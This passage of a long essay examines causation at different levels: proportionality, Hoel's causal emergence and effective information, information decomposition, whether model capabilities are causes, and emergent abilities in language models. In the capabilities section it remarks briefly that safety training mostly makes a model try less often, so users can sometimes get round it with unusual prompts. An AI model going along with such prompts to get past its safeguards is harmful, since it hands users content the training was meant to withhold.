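The answer is sound, but because changing the voltage always changes the charges, the clamp experiment alone cannot show that the voltage matters and the exact arrangement of charges does not. To show that, researchers would have to compare different arrangements that give the same voltage. If the channels respond the same way to all of them, but differently when the voltage changes, their response depends on the voltage and not on how the charges producing it are arranged. Kim could still maintain that the charges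 produced the response on each occasion, and this comparison could not test that claim.

### Choosing the variables

All these accounts assume that someone has already chosen sensible variables. Franklin-Hall argues that interventionists have no principled way to choose them, and that proportionality therefore cannot explain why higher-level explanations are sometimes better.

Woodward proposed in 2010 that a causal claim is proportional when different values of the cause go with different values of the effect. Franklin-Hall points out that a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, meets this requirement. The pigeon pecks at a scarlet target and not at a cyan one, so these values match the effect as well as red and not-red do. Anyone can construct a similar low-level variable for any effect that depends on something, so the requirement gives no reason to prefer the higher level.

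Requiring the cause variable to cover all the possibilities would rule out "scarlet or cyan", which leaves out every other colour, but it would also make the cause too broad. A real pigeon might also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain with electricity. The variable that covers the most possibilities is therefore "red target or food or tickling or electrical stimulation", which no scientist would accept as an explanation. Likewise, an ecologist who explains a fall in rabbit numbers by a rise in fox numbers would have to cite "foxes or floods or hunters or influenza or earthquakes" instead.

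Franklin-Hall also considers a preference for stable relationships, which hold under a wide range of background conditions. Red targets cause pecking only if there is enough light, while food might cause it only if moving air carries its smell. The long list depends on more conditions than any one item in it, so stability seems to count against it. But someone could write every condition into the variable, as in "a red target in good light, or food in moving air". The relationship would then be perfectly stable, but the explanation would be even emptier.

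Woodward accepts that the 2010 definition was inadequate. The replacement compares explanations by how fully they show what the effect depends on. The explanation "scarlet rather than cyan" does badly because it omits the other colours. Woodward grants that a complete list of shades, with the pigeon's response to each, does as well as "red". Proportionality therefore permits the coarser variable without requiring it, which concedes much of Franklin-Hall's first objection.

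Woodward answers the overshooting objection by arguing that scientists should use separate variables for things they can manipulate separately and that work by different pathways. Targets, food and tickling would then be three variables. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* observes that this proposal still needs a precise way to count pathways and interventions. Jäger instead admits only natural properties, but that doesn't solve every case. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, and he also died because he drank some poison. "Poison" is more general and not obviously less natural, yet "hemlock" is at least as good an explanation.

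Franklin-Hall's objections are compatible with redness causing the pecking, but they show that passing an interventionist test is not enough to make a variable explanatory. For example, a researcher could define a variable that is 1 whenever a neural network's activations will lead it to answer "yes" and 0 otherwise. Changing that variable would always change the answer, whichever activations realised it, but the variable would not explain how the network reached its answer.

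## Measuring causation at different scales

Choosing variables would be easier if researchers could measure how tightly causes and effects are linked at each level. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has proposed ways to do this, and argues that a higher-level description sometimes scores better than the lower-level one it reduces to. He calls this causal emergence, which is a form of weak emergence.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that reads 20 °C. Someone who knew the state of every particle in the room could predict the reading. But that exact arrangement wasn't necessary for it, because countless others would have produced the same reading. The temperature was necessary, which is also why it is the proportional cause in Yablo's sense. An effect can also be described in too much detail. A signal that reaches a neuron may reliably make it fire, but random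 molecular motion prevents the signal from determining exactly which ions cross the membrane.

### Effective information

Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi published the first version of the theory in 2013. It relies on a quantity called effective information, which Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, calculates by imagining an experiment. The experimenter puts a system into each of its n possible states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the amount that knowing the starting state reduces uncertainty about the next one:

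EI = H(next state) − H(next state, given the starting state)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If n outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n, so four equally likely outcomes give 2 bits.

For example, a system might have four states, where states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability and state 4 always leads to itself. If the experimenter starts the system in each state equally often, all four next states are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Knowing that the system started in 4 removes all of this uncertainty, while knowing that it started in 1, 2 or 3 leaves three equally likely outcomes, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

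We can now group the first three states into a macrostate A and call the fourth B. Each of these always leads to itself. With two equally likely starting states and no noise, the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description has half as many states but scores 0.19 bits higher.

This is possible because effective information is the product of the description's size, log₂ n, which falls from 2 to 1, and its effectiveness, which rises from 0.41 to 1. Effectiveness is determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is 1 when every state has only one possible successor and 0 when every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy measures how much the effects of different states overlap, and is 1 when all states lead to the same successor.

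In the four-state system, degeneracy is zero at both levels, so the whole gain comes from reduced noise. Hoel also describes a network of six logic gates that has no noise. Each gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs were 1, so many of the network's 64 states lead to the same next state. Its effective information is 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. The best grouping has eight macrostates, each leading to a different next macrostate, so its effective information is 3 bits, the maximum for eight states.

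Hoel compares such groupings to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender sets the state of the four-state system and a receiver reads the next state. If each state is a separate signal, the sender puts in 2 bits per step, but noise destroys 1.19 of them on average. If states 1, 2 and 3 all mean "0" and state 4 means "1", the sender puts in 1 bit per step, and it always arrives. Noise can still turn state 1 into state 3, but both mean "0". A twelve-bit message takes twelve steps instead of six and contains no errors.

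### Causal Emergence 2.0

The first version of the theory picked out the single scale with the most effective information. Hoel came to think this didn't account for systems with several important scales, such as a computer, which has circuits, machine code and an operating system.

The 2025 version starts from two ideas that Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, traced through many existing measures. A cause c is sufficient for an effect e to the degree that it makes e likely, and necessary to the degree that e would be unlikely without it:

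sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | not c)

Determinism generalises sufficiency, and low degeneracy generalises necessity. Hoel's combined score is determinism minus degeneracy, which is the old effectiveness without the size factor. Hoel then follows a path from the finest description to a coarser one and credits each step with the change in the score. For the four-state system, one such path gives these results:

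| Description | Effective information (bits) | Combined score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 separate | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 and 2 grouped | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 1, 2 and 3 grouped | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Most groupings do worse than this. Grouping state 1 with state 4, for example, lowers the score to about 0.05.

In Hoel's main example, four of a system's eight states have identical transition probabilities. The score starts at 0.66 and rises as these four merge, reaching 1 when they form a single macrostate. Merging more states does not raise the score further.

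Hoel also measures how widely the gains spread across scales, which he calls emergent complexity. If pᵢ is the share of the total gain that comes from step i, then

emergent complexity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Emergent complexity is zero when one merger of states supplies the whole gain in causation, and highest when every merger contributes equally. Hoel compares two systems that each have two groups of four states. In the first, all the states in a group behave alike, the last merger contributes most, and the emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one state in each group behaves differently from the rest, so more of the gain comes from intermediate scales and the emergent complexity is 2.07 bits.

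A single path leaves out most of the possible scales. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) therefore compares all of them, and credits each scale only with its improvement over the best finer scale below it. In a five-state system with one source state, a cycle of two states and two sink states, only five of the 52 possible groupings received any credit. The grouping into source, cycle and sinks received the most.

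A grouping can receive credit without being a natural level. In the four-state system, grouping 1 with 2, 1 with 3 or 2 with 3 would each receive 0.17, although nothing distinguishes these pairs from one another. They receive credit because each is a step towards a better grouping.

### How often to choose each state

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the original result is a "normalization trick". In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), he points out that the calculation assumes that all microstates are equally frequent at the lower level and that all macrostates are equally frequent at the higher one. These assumptions conflict whenever some macrostates contain more microstates than others.

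In the four-state system, an experimenter who chooses each microstate equally often puts the system in A three-quarters of the time. With those proportions, the effective information is 0.81 bits at both levels. If the experimenter instead chooses state 4 half the time and each of the other microstates a sixth of the time, the effective information at the lower level rises to 1 bit. The gain comes entirely from choosing state 4 more often. Aaronson adds that someone who knows the microstate can always work out the macrostate, so they can predict what happens next at least as well as someone who knows only the macrostate.

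Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson's proposal would make higher-level causation depend on irrelevant details. To measure how a light switch affects a bulb, an experimenter tries "up" and "down" equally often, as in a randomised trial, and does not weight the two positions by the number of ways to arrange the atoms in each.

That is a good reason to use equal proportions when studying the switch. But the two scores then come from different experiments, so a higher score for the macrostates doesn't show that the microstate description leaves anything out.

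Comolatti and Hoel found gains at higher levels under several measures of causation and several ways of choosing the interventions. The one exception was overall effective information calculated with the observed frequencies, which is close to the comparison Aaronson wanted. Hoel therefore says that equal proportions are recommended in the newer theory but not required.

In the four-state system, the combined score still rises from 0.41 to 0.81 if A occurs three times as often as B. Both descriptions carry 0.81 bits. The score is this amount divided by the most each description could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two, so the rise reflects only the smaller number of states.

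Average sufficiency involves no such division, and it rises from 0.5 to 1, but the effect has changed along with the cause. State 1 already guaranteed that the system would remain in one of the first three states. Its sufficiency is low at the lower level because only exact next states count as effects there.

### Which groupings to allow

Total cholesterol is an example of a poor grouping. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* explains that it consists mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two people can have the same total but very different risks, so "set total cholesterol to a medium level" is an ambiguous instruction.

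Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, argue that Hoel's method allows ambiguous interventions of this kind. Hoel defines an intervention on a macrostate as the average of interventions on its microstates. This gives a definite number but hides the differences between them. Eberhardt and Lee also show that Hoel's groupings can fail the commuting condition.

In the paper's published review record, a referee replied that merging causes with opposing effects should lower the score, so a search for the best grouping would avoid it. This holds for strong conflicts but not for mild ones. Suppose state 1 in the four-state system has a 10% chance of moving to 4, and otherwise moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. "Put the system in A" is now ambiguous, because the chance of leaving A is 10% from state 1 and zero from states 2 and 3. The grouping still scores 0.89 bits, more than the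 0.73 for the full description.

Hoel's 2025 paper deals with the problem by discarding every grouping that fails a strict consistency test, in which the coarse description must match the detailed one for five steps from every starting state. Jansma and Hoel dropped the test later the same year. They say dropping it made no significant difference to their results but do not show the data, so the objection still applies to the most recent version.

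Finding the best grouping also takes a lot of computation. Eight states have 4,140 possible groupings, and to handle systems of 40 states, Jansma and Hoel used a search that samples promising paths. They also assume that the researcher already knows every transition probability. A hundred neurons, each either on or off, would have about 10³⁰ states to group.

Researchers have nevertheless applied the first version to large data sets by treating the nodes of a network as states. One such study, described in the survey *Emergence*, examined protein networks in more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones.

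### More causation or a better description

Even a measure without these problems might show only that some descriptions are more useful than others. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that this is all Hoel has established. Every intervention on a macrostate is also an intervention on some microstate. If grouping the states added causal power, something should also change at the lower level, but only the description of the system changes. Dewhurst regards the measure as a useful way to find Dennett's real patterns, since it identifies descriptions that make prediction and intervention more reliable.

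Hoel later argued that higher scales add causal power of their own without taking any from lower ones, which avoids a contest between levels like the one in Kim's exclusion argument. But the four-state calculation supports Dewhurst, because the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone groups its states, and the size of the gain depends on how the experimenter chooses interventions and counts effects.

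The theory also rules out any gain when each microstate has exactly one successor and no two microstates share one. In classical mechanics, an isolated system behaves like this if the description includes every particle. Hoel accepts this, but answers that a model with no noise or overlap would have to cover the whole universe, leaving nobody outside it to intervene. Ordinary scientific models do contain both, but in many of them the noise comes from things that the lower-level model omits. A higher-level model can then score better because it is less sensitive to those omissions.

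### Comparing a whole with its parts

Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2020, which compares the whole with its separate parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain the method behind it in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. The method divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four components: what only the first source provides, what only the second provides, what either could provide alone (redundancy), and what they provide only together (synergy).

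A staircase light with a switch at each end is an example of pure synergy. The light is on when the switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one doesn't help you predict whether the light is on, but you can be certain if you know both.

To test whether a macrostate V is emergent, one can compare how well V predicts its own future with how well the individual parts X₁, X₂ and so on predict it:

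Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. Suppose a program gives three bits new random values at every step, but keeps the number of ones odd if it was odd and even if it was even. Whether the number is odd or even now provides 1 bit of information about whether it will be odd or even next. None of the three bits alone provides any, so Ψ is 1. If the three bits are instead permanent copies of one another and V is their shared value, each part provides the full bit and Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2. A positive value indicates emergence in this sense, but a negative one doesn't rule it out, because the formula subtracts information shared by several parts more than once.

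This approach can use a system's ordinary behaviour, so it doesn't require setting the system to each of its states equally often. It also supports a weaker claim than Hoel's. Knowing whether the number of ones is odd allows better prediction than knowing any single bit, but no better than knowing all three bits, the complete microstate.

Hoel objects that mutual information depends on how much a system varies. In a ring of gates that each copy their neighbour, every gate controls the next. If all the gates always start at 1, nothing varies and the mutual information is zero, even though the causal relations are the same. The referee who defended Hoel's groupings suggested that Hoel's measure suits questions about how a mechanism responds, while Rosas's suits questions about what a system actually does.

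Information decomposition also depends on researchers' choices. The standard equations for two sources have four unknowns but only three constraints, so researchers must add a definition of redundancy, and some proposed definitions rest on incompatible requirements. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine what the parts, target or timescale should be. With six or more sources, the full calculation is intractable. Liu and Zhang note that effective information, synergy and other proposed indicators can rank the same system differently.

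### Measurements on trained networks

Hoel suggests that Causal Emergence 2.0 could help researchers interpret neural networks, but the 2025 papers use small artificial systems. Information decomposition has been used more. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies it to the activations of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. It reports that causal emergence, calculated with formulas for bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, predicts an agent's final reward. This result alone doesn't show that emergence makes the agents better.

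Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used both measurements and interventions to study language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026). They examined attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They recorded the size of each head's output for every token (a word or piece of a word) and calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads. Synergy was highest in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated the early and late ones. Randomly initialised networks lacked this pattern, so it comes from training.

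According to Riedl and Rosas, disabling the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling the redundant ones. Further training of the synergistic regions also produced larger gains with reinforcement learning, but not when the model learned from example answers. The disabling experiment is good evidence that these heads matter for such tasks. But redundant heads can by definition replace one another, so some of the difference would appear regardless of what the synergistic heads did. Pairwise scores based on the size of each head's output also can't show what the heads compute together.

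High synergy doesn't guarantee success. In an experiment by Riedl, groups of ten language-model agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Groups with no special instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordination. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success. Groups did better when members both played different roles and worked towards the same goal.

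## Whether a capability can itself be a cause

Suppose a company uses a language model to prepare invoices. A customer orders a kettle for £23 and a toaster for £34, and the model writes a total of £57. When someone asks why the total is correct, an employee answers, "Because the model can add." This sounds like a causal explanation, but it mentions only an ability that the model had before the order arrived and would have had if nobody had ordered anything. It doesn't mention any weight, activation or step in the calculation.

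A capability is what a system can reliably do under suitable conditions, whether or not it is doing it now. It is therefore a disposition, like fragility. *The Material Mind*, by the philosopher Kistler, explains that a fragile vase is one that would break if it fell on a hard surface in ordinary circumstances. A vase that never leaves its shelf can still be fragile, just as a model can be capable of addition while it is translating a letter.

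### Capabilities, performances and scores

A performance is what a system does on one occasion. A model that can add may get an invoice wrong through an unlucky random choice of words, and one that can't add may guess correctly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats a capability as a regularity across many similar test items. A single failure may only mean that the question was ambiguous or that the marking software misread the answer.

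A capability is also different from a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking them. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that most capabilities have no benchmark, and that a model can do well on a benchmark for the wrong reason. The language model BERT, for example, scored highly on tests of whether one statement follows from another. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues found that three simple rules could largely explain its success. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. By that rule, "the lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "the judge thanked the lawyer". BERT did worse on new examples where the rules gave the wrong answer.

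A capability is also distinct from the mechanism that produces the results. Two networks might both be able to add, one by working column by column and the other by looking up the answers in a stored table.

A claim about a capability has to specify the system, the task and the conditions. If the company's software sends every sum to a calculator, the whole system can add even if the network can't. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, defines a capability as the probability of success when an experimenter sets the conditions. Suppose the model has to read the prices from a photograph of the order. Its "natural" capability at adding is how often it gets the total right without help, and its "intrinsic" capability is how often it does so when the experimenter supplies the correct prices. If these are 60% and 99%, the model can add but has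 trouble reading the prices. The experimenter can also supply wrong prices to measure how far they mislead the model.

### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin think that when most researchers say a model can do something, they mean there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds. This definition is too generous, because almost any model would be reliable if each prompt included the answer.

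Their own definition adapts an old idea about people, that someone can do whatever they would do if they tried. A model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which its output is reliably correct, across different questions, when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They call this directedness "trying" for short, without assuming that the model wants or intends anything.

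To check whether a model is trying to add, a tester can change the question. If "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is 24 + 34?", the answer should change. If it becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", the answer should stay the same. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but it would still be 57 for 24 + 34, so the model isn't trying to add. Testers discard such outputs and count how many of the rest are correct. If they have to discard nearly all the outputs, the rest are only weak evidence about whether the model can add.

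Systematic mistakes are harder to classify. A model that never carried a digit would answer 71 to 47 + 34. It passes the test for trying, so one could say either that it tries to add and fails, or that it succeeds at a different task, adding without carrying. If testers discarded every systematic error as success at a different task, they would conclude that almost any model could add. Harding and Sharadin reduce this risk by having testers set the test for trying in advance, and they accept that behaviour alone may not settle which explanation is best. In some cases, researchers would have to look inside the model.

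A model that never tries raises another problem. Suppose training made a model refuse to produce hate speech whatever anyone typed. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin suggest adding a requirement that the model has some practically available way to produce the result, where whether a way counts as available depends on how likely the model is to use it. They think real safety training mostly makes a model try less often, which is why users can sometimes get round it with an unusual prompt.

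### A model that needs the right prompt

A model might usually get long sums wrong when asked only for the answer, but nearly always get them right when prompted to work column by column. Such a model can add by Harding and Sharadin's definition, because succeeding under one suitable set of conditions is enough. They compare a poor prompt to bad lighting, which can stop an expert from recognising a forged vase without making them any less of an expert.

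A few solved examples in a prompt may get the model to try the right task, while asking it to write out its steps makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A capability is present only if a model does well on average over a range of questions and prompts, and still does when the wording changes slightly. It is latent if researchers can bring it out only by special prompting or by altering the model's activations, and absent if the model would need more training. By this standard, the model that needs the column-by-column prompt has only a latent capability.

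The two definitions suit different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether any user could get dangerous instructions from a model should look for the prompt that works best. The invoicing company needs to know how the model does with the prompt its software uses. But the generous definition needs some limit on how much a prompt can supply, because if the prompt contains complete instructions for addition, success mainly shows that the model can follow instructions.

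### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Critics of dispositions say that explanations citing them are generally empty in the same way. They argue that we have to learn from experience what causes what, but if "can add" means "reliably gets sums right", we already know from the meaning of the words that a model that can add gets sums right.

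Kistler replies that the meaning supports only a general statement, such as "opium puts people to sleep in ordinary circumstances". It doesn't follow that a particular smoker fell asleep, since they may also have taken caffeine. Even if they did fall asleep, something else may have caused it. Similarly, a fragile glass might break because it fell on a landmine, which would have destroyed a sturdy one too.

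The invoice total might instead have been right because the customer had written "£57" at the bottom of the order and the model copied it. The model would still be able to add, but that wouldn't be why the total was correct. The employee's explanation could therefore have been false, and nobody could find that out by thinking about what "add" means.

### Whether the mechanism does all the work

Kistler sets out and criticises a different argument against dispositions as causes, which Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson gave in 1982. Every disposition has a causal basis, the property that produces its effects. In a fragile glass, this is something about the bonds between molecules. Fragility is not identical to that basis, because other fragile things have different bases and this glass could have been fragile for a different reason. But the basis and the fall together are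 enough to break the glass. So, as in Kim's exclusion argument, the fragility itself seems to contribute nothing to the effect.

The same reasoning applies to the model. Being able to add means having some mechanism that turns prices into their total, and that mechanism produces the "57".

Jackson later developed a reply with Philip Pettit, in which they accept that the mechanism alone produces the effect. When water boiling in a sealed flask cracks the glass, a particular fast molecule breaks a particular bond, but the temperature of the water ensured that some molecule would. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites the temperature a program explanation, because a computer program similarly ensures a result that the machine's electrical processes produce. The capability likewise ensures that the model contains a suitable mechanism. Citing the capability also shows that a model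 with a different adding mechanism would have got the total right, which a description of the mechanism leaves out.

Critics object that this reply does not answer Kim, because a property can ensure that there is a cause without being one. That is a good objection if causes have to produce their effects. The reply is also weaker for capabilities than for temperature. Physics explains why hot water contains fast molecules, whereas a capability ensures that there is a mechanism only because having a mechanism is part of what "capability" means.

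Kistler defends the stronger view that cognitive abilities are real properties of whole systems and causes in their own right. In this view, being dispositional is a feature of descriptions, not of properties. "Fragile" and "made of fine clay" can both imply that a vase would break if it fell, but only "fragile" implies this by its meaning. We can also describe a gas's temperature as a disposition to have a certain pressure at a certain volume, but temperature still has effects.

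Kistler adds that the property responsible for an ability's effects need not belong to the system's parts. For example, Roger Shepard used people's judgments of similarity to work out how they represent colours. If the colours lay along a line in the order of the rainbow, red and violet would seem the least alike, but people find them more like each other than like green. The representation must therefore have at least two dimensions, and the colours form a circle. Shepard did not need to know which neurons were involved, and the representation belongs to the person, not to any one neuron.

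Kistler thinks causation requires more than dependence. If a radio station's signal reaches two towns at the same moment, it wouldn't have reached one without reaching the other, but neither arrival caused the other. In *The Causal Efficacy of High-Level Properties*, a later chapter of the book, Kistler requires a physical process that carries energy or another conserved quantity from cause to effect. A law, which may have exceptions, then determines which properties of the cause were responsible. When one billiard ball sets another moving, the first ball's momentum is responsible, not its colour. An ability can be responsible in the same way if laws about the whole system link it to what the system does. Finding the mechanism is the best way to explain how the ability has its effects, but the ability would have them even if nobody found the mechanism.

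The law has to do more than repeat the definition of the ability. Kistler's example of electric charge suggests a test. A charged particle accelerates in an electric field, attracts particles of opposite charge, and follows a curved path when it moves across a magnetic field. Charge explains all of these effects, so it is more than a name for any one of them. If one property of a model explains why it gets totals right, spots errors in other people's totals, and gives the right change, we have good reason to call that property a cause. If a separate mechanism handles each task, "can add" may be only a name for the results.

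Kistler's view is more convincing for similar systems than for everything that can add. People's visual systems are much alike, so we can reasonably expect laws about how they represent colour. But a child, a pocket calculator and a language model may have nothing in common except that they get sums right. If so, the ability to add is like jade in Kim's example.

### Swapping the mechanism

The part of the model that does addition works column by column. Suppose engineers could replace it with a table of answers to all 8,100 sums of two numbers from 10 to 99 and leave everything else alone. The invoice would still come to £57. If they removed the part without replacing it, the total would be wrong.

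If a cause is something that makes a difference to the outcome, and the swap counts as a close enough alternative, then the ability to add two-digit numbers caused the correct total and the particular mechanism did not. McKitrick (2005), in *Are dispositions causally relevant?*, similarly concludes that dispositions are causally relevant on the most plausible accounts of causal relevance. As with the neuron's voltage, the comparison can't refute the view that whichever mechanism was present produced the total.

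The swap also shows how far each model's capability extends. If the customer adds a £120 coffee machine to the order, the column method gives £177, but the table has no entry for 57 + 120. The mechanism makes no difference to sums of two-digit numbers but does to larger ones, so "the model can add" would be too broad a claim about the model with the table.

### When a capability explains something

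A capability doesn't explain a result if it is just another name for that result. For instance, if "can translate French" just means getting at least 900 of 1,000 chosen sentences right, it doesn't explain why a model got 920 right. It implies only that the model scored at least 900, which we already knew.

The employee's explanation of the invoice is informative if there is independent evidence that the model can add, such as tests on sums that were not in its training data. The explanation then implies that the model did not guess the total or copy it from the order, and that the total would have been £58 if the kettle had cost £24. But it leaves out how the model adds, so the company can't use it to predict whether the model will get the total right on an order much longer than any the company has tested.

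## Claims that capabilities emerge as language models grow

Machine-learning researchers often call a capability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Most of them take this definition from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), who added in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. This definition compares several systems of different sizes, whereas weak and strong emergence compare two descriptions of one system.

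Three-digit addition became a standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights) got 1% of the sums right. A model with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Yet as models grew, their loss, which measures how badly they predict the next token of a text, fell smoothly.

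### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

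| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on whole answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

From the first row to the second, accuracy per token less than doubles, but accuracy on whole answers rises nineteenfold. A similar effect could explain the addition scores. If each sum had three tokens, per-token accuracies of 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93 would give whole-answer scores of about 1%, 8% and 80%. The gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters is also wide, so we can't tell from these three scores how sudden the rise was.

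Small tests make improvement look more sudden than it is. A model that gets each token right 20% of the time would get about three five-token answers in 10,000 completely right, so it would usually score zero on a test with 1,000 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues used larger tests, every GPT-3 model they tried did better than chance at two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer, the scores improved smoothly with model size.

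Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent there appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match. The other gives a point if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, so on a two-option question, raising that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from zero to one. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by counting an image as reconstructed only if the error was below a cutoff.

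Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only the first digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the calculation in the table. Accuracy on whole answers can rise steeply while accuracy on tokens rises gradually, and both measures can accurately describe the same outputs.

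The calculation does not explain why accuracy per token improves. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and called it incomplete, partly for this reason. They found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved before the scores did, but they couldn't predict from this when the scores would rise. A smooth curve also can't show whether larger models add by a new method or just guess better.

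Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The experiments, however, compared ways of marking answers rather than a whole with its parts. The paper is worded more carefully than his remark, and leaves open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities that its argument does not explain away.

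### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

Later studies looked for abrupt changes that don't depend on an all-or-nothing score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them throughout training on twelve benchmarks. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

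On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, and on these no model did better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also tried two continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the right option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, improved earlier. But until it reached the threshold, no model did better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

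This is good evidence that the scoring rule did not create the threshold for exam questions. However, scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so the results show a delayed start more than a jump. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens.

Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. They found thresholds in both model size and the share of biographies in the mix. These thresholds, too, appeared in a continuous measure, the loss on text held back from training.

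### Chance differences between training runs

Most studies of scale train only one model of each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

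At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some networks failing and others doing well. If a researcher trains only one network of each size, the curve may jump just because the smaller network happened to fail and the larger one happened to do well. The share of networks that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually with size. The two clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

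They did find one abrupt change. Very small networks never succeeded, whatever the seed, but a cluster of successful networks appeared as soon as the networks had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. These sizes were often well below the size at which most networks succeeded. There can therefore be a real minimum size for learning a task, but it may be much smaller than the size at which a single series of models seems to learn it.

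In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks of each size to turn statements into questions. They chose test sentences on which the correct grammatical rule gives 100% and a shortcut based on word order gives 0%. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks followed a rule more consistently, but for some it was the wrong rule. This test reveals more about what the networks learned than a typical benchmark does, because each rule predicts a different score.

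Their experiment with a pretrained language model is harder to interpret. They reset the last part of the 0.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 in 80 different ways and trained each resulting copy further on news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, the copies again split into two clusters. The copies in the lower cluster scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format. The split therefore partly reflected whether a copy had learned the format, not only how well it knew the subjects.

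Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models. This counts against the idea that each ability appears at the same size in all models. But the models differed in design and training data, and if each family jumped at a different size, the average could still be smooth.

Abrupt changes may not require large models. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with only 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Early in training, when the network began producing real words instead of fragments, statistics about its words changed abruptly, but the loss did not. One of these statistics was the number of correct words, and a word is correct only if every letter is. Schaeffer's argument therefore also applies to that count,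 with letters in place of tokens.

### When a new mechanism forms

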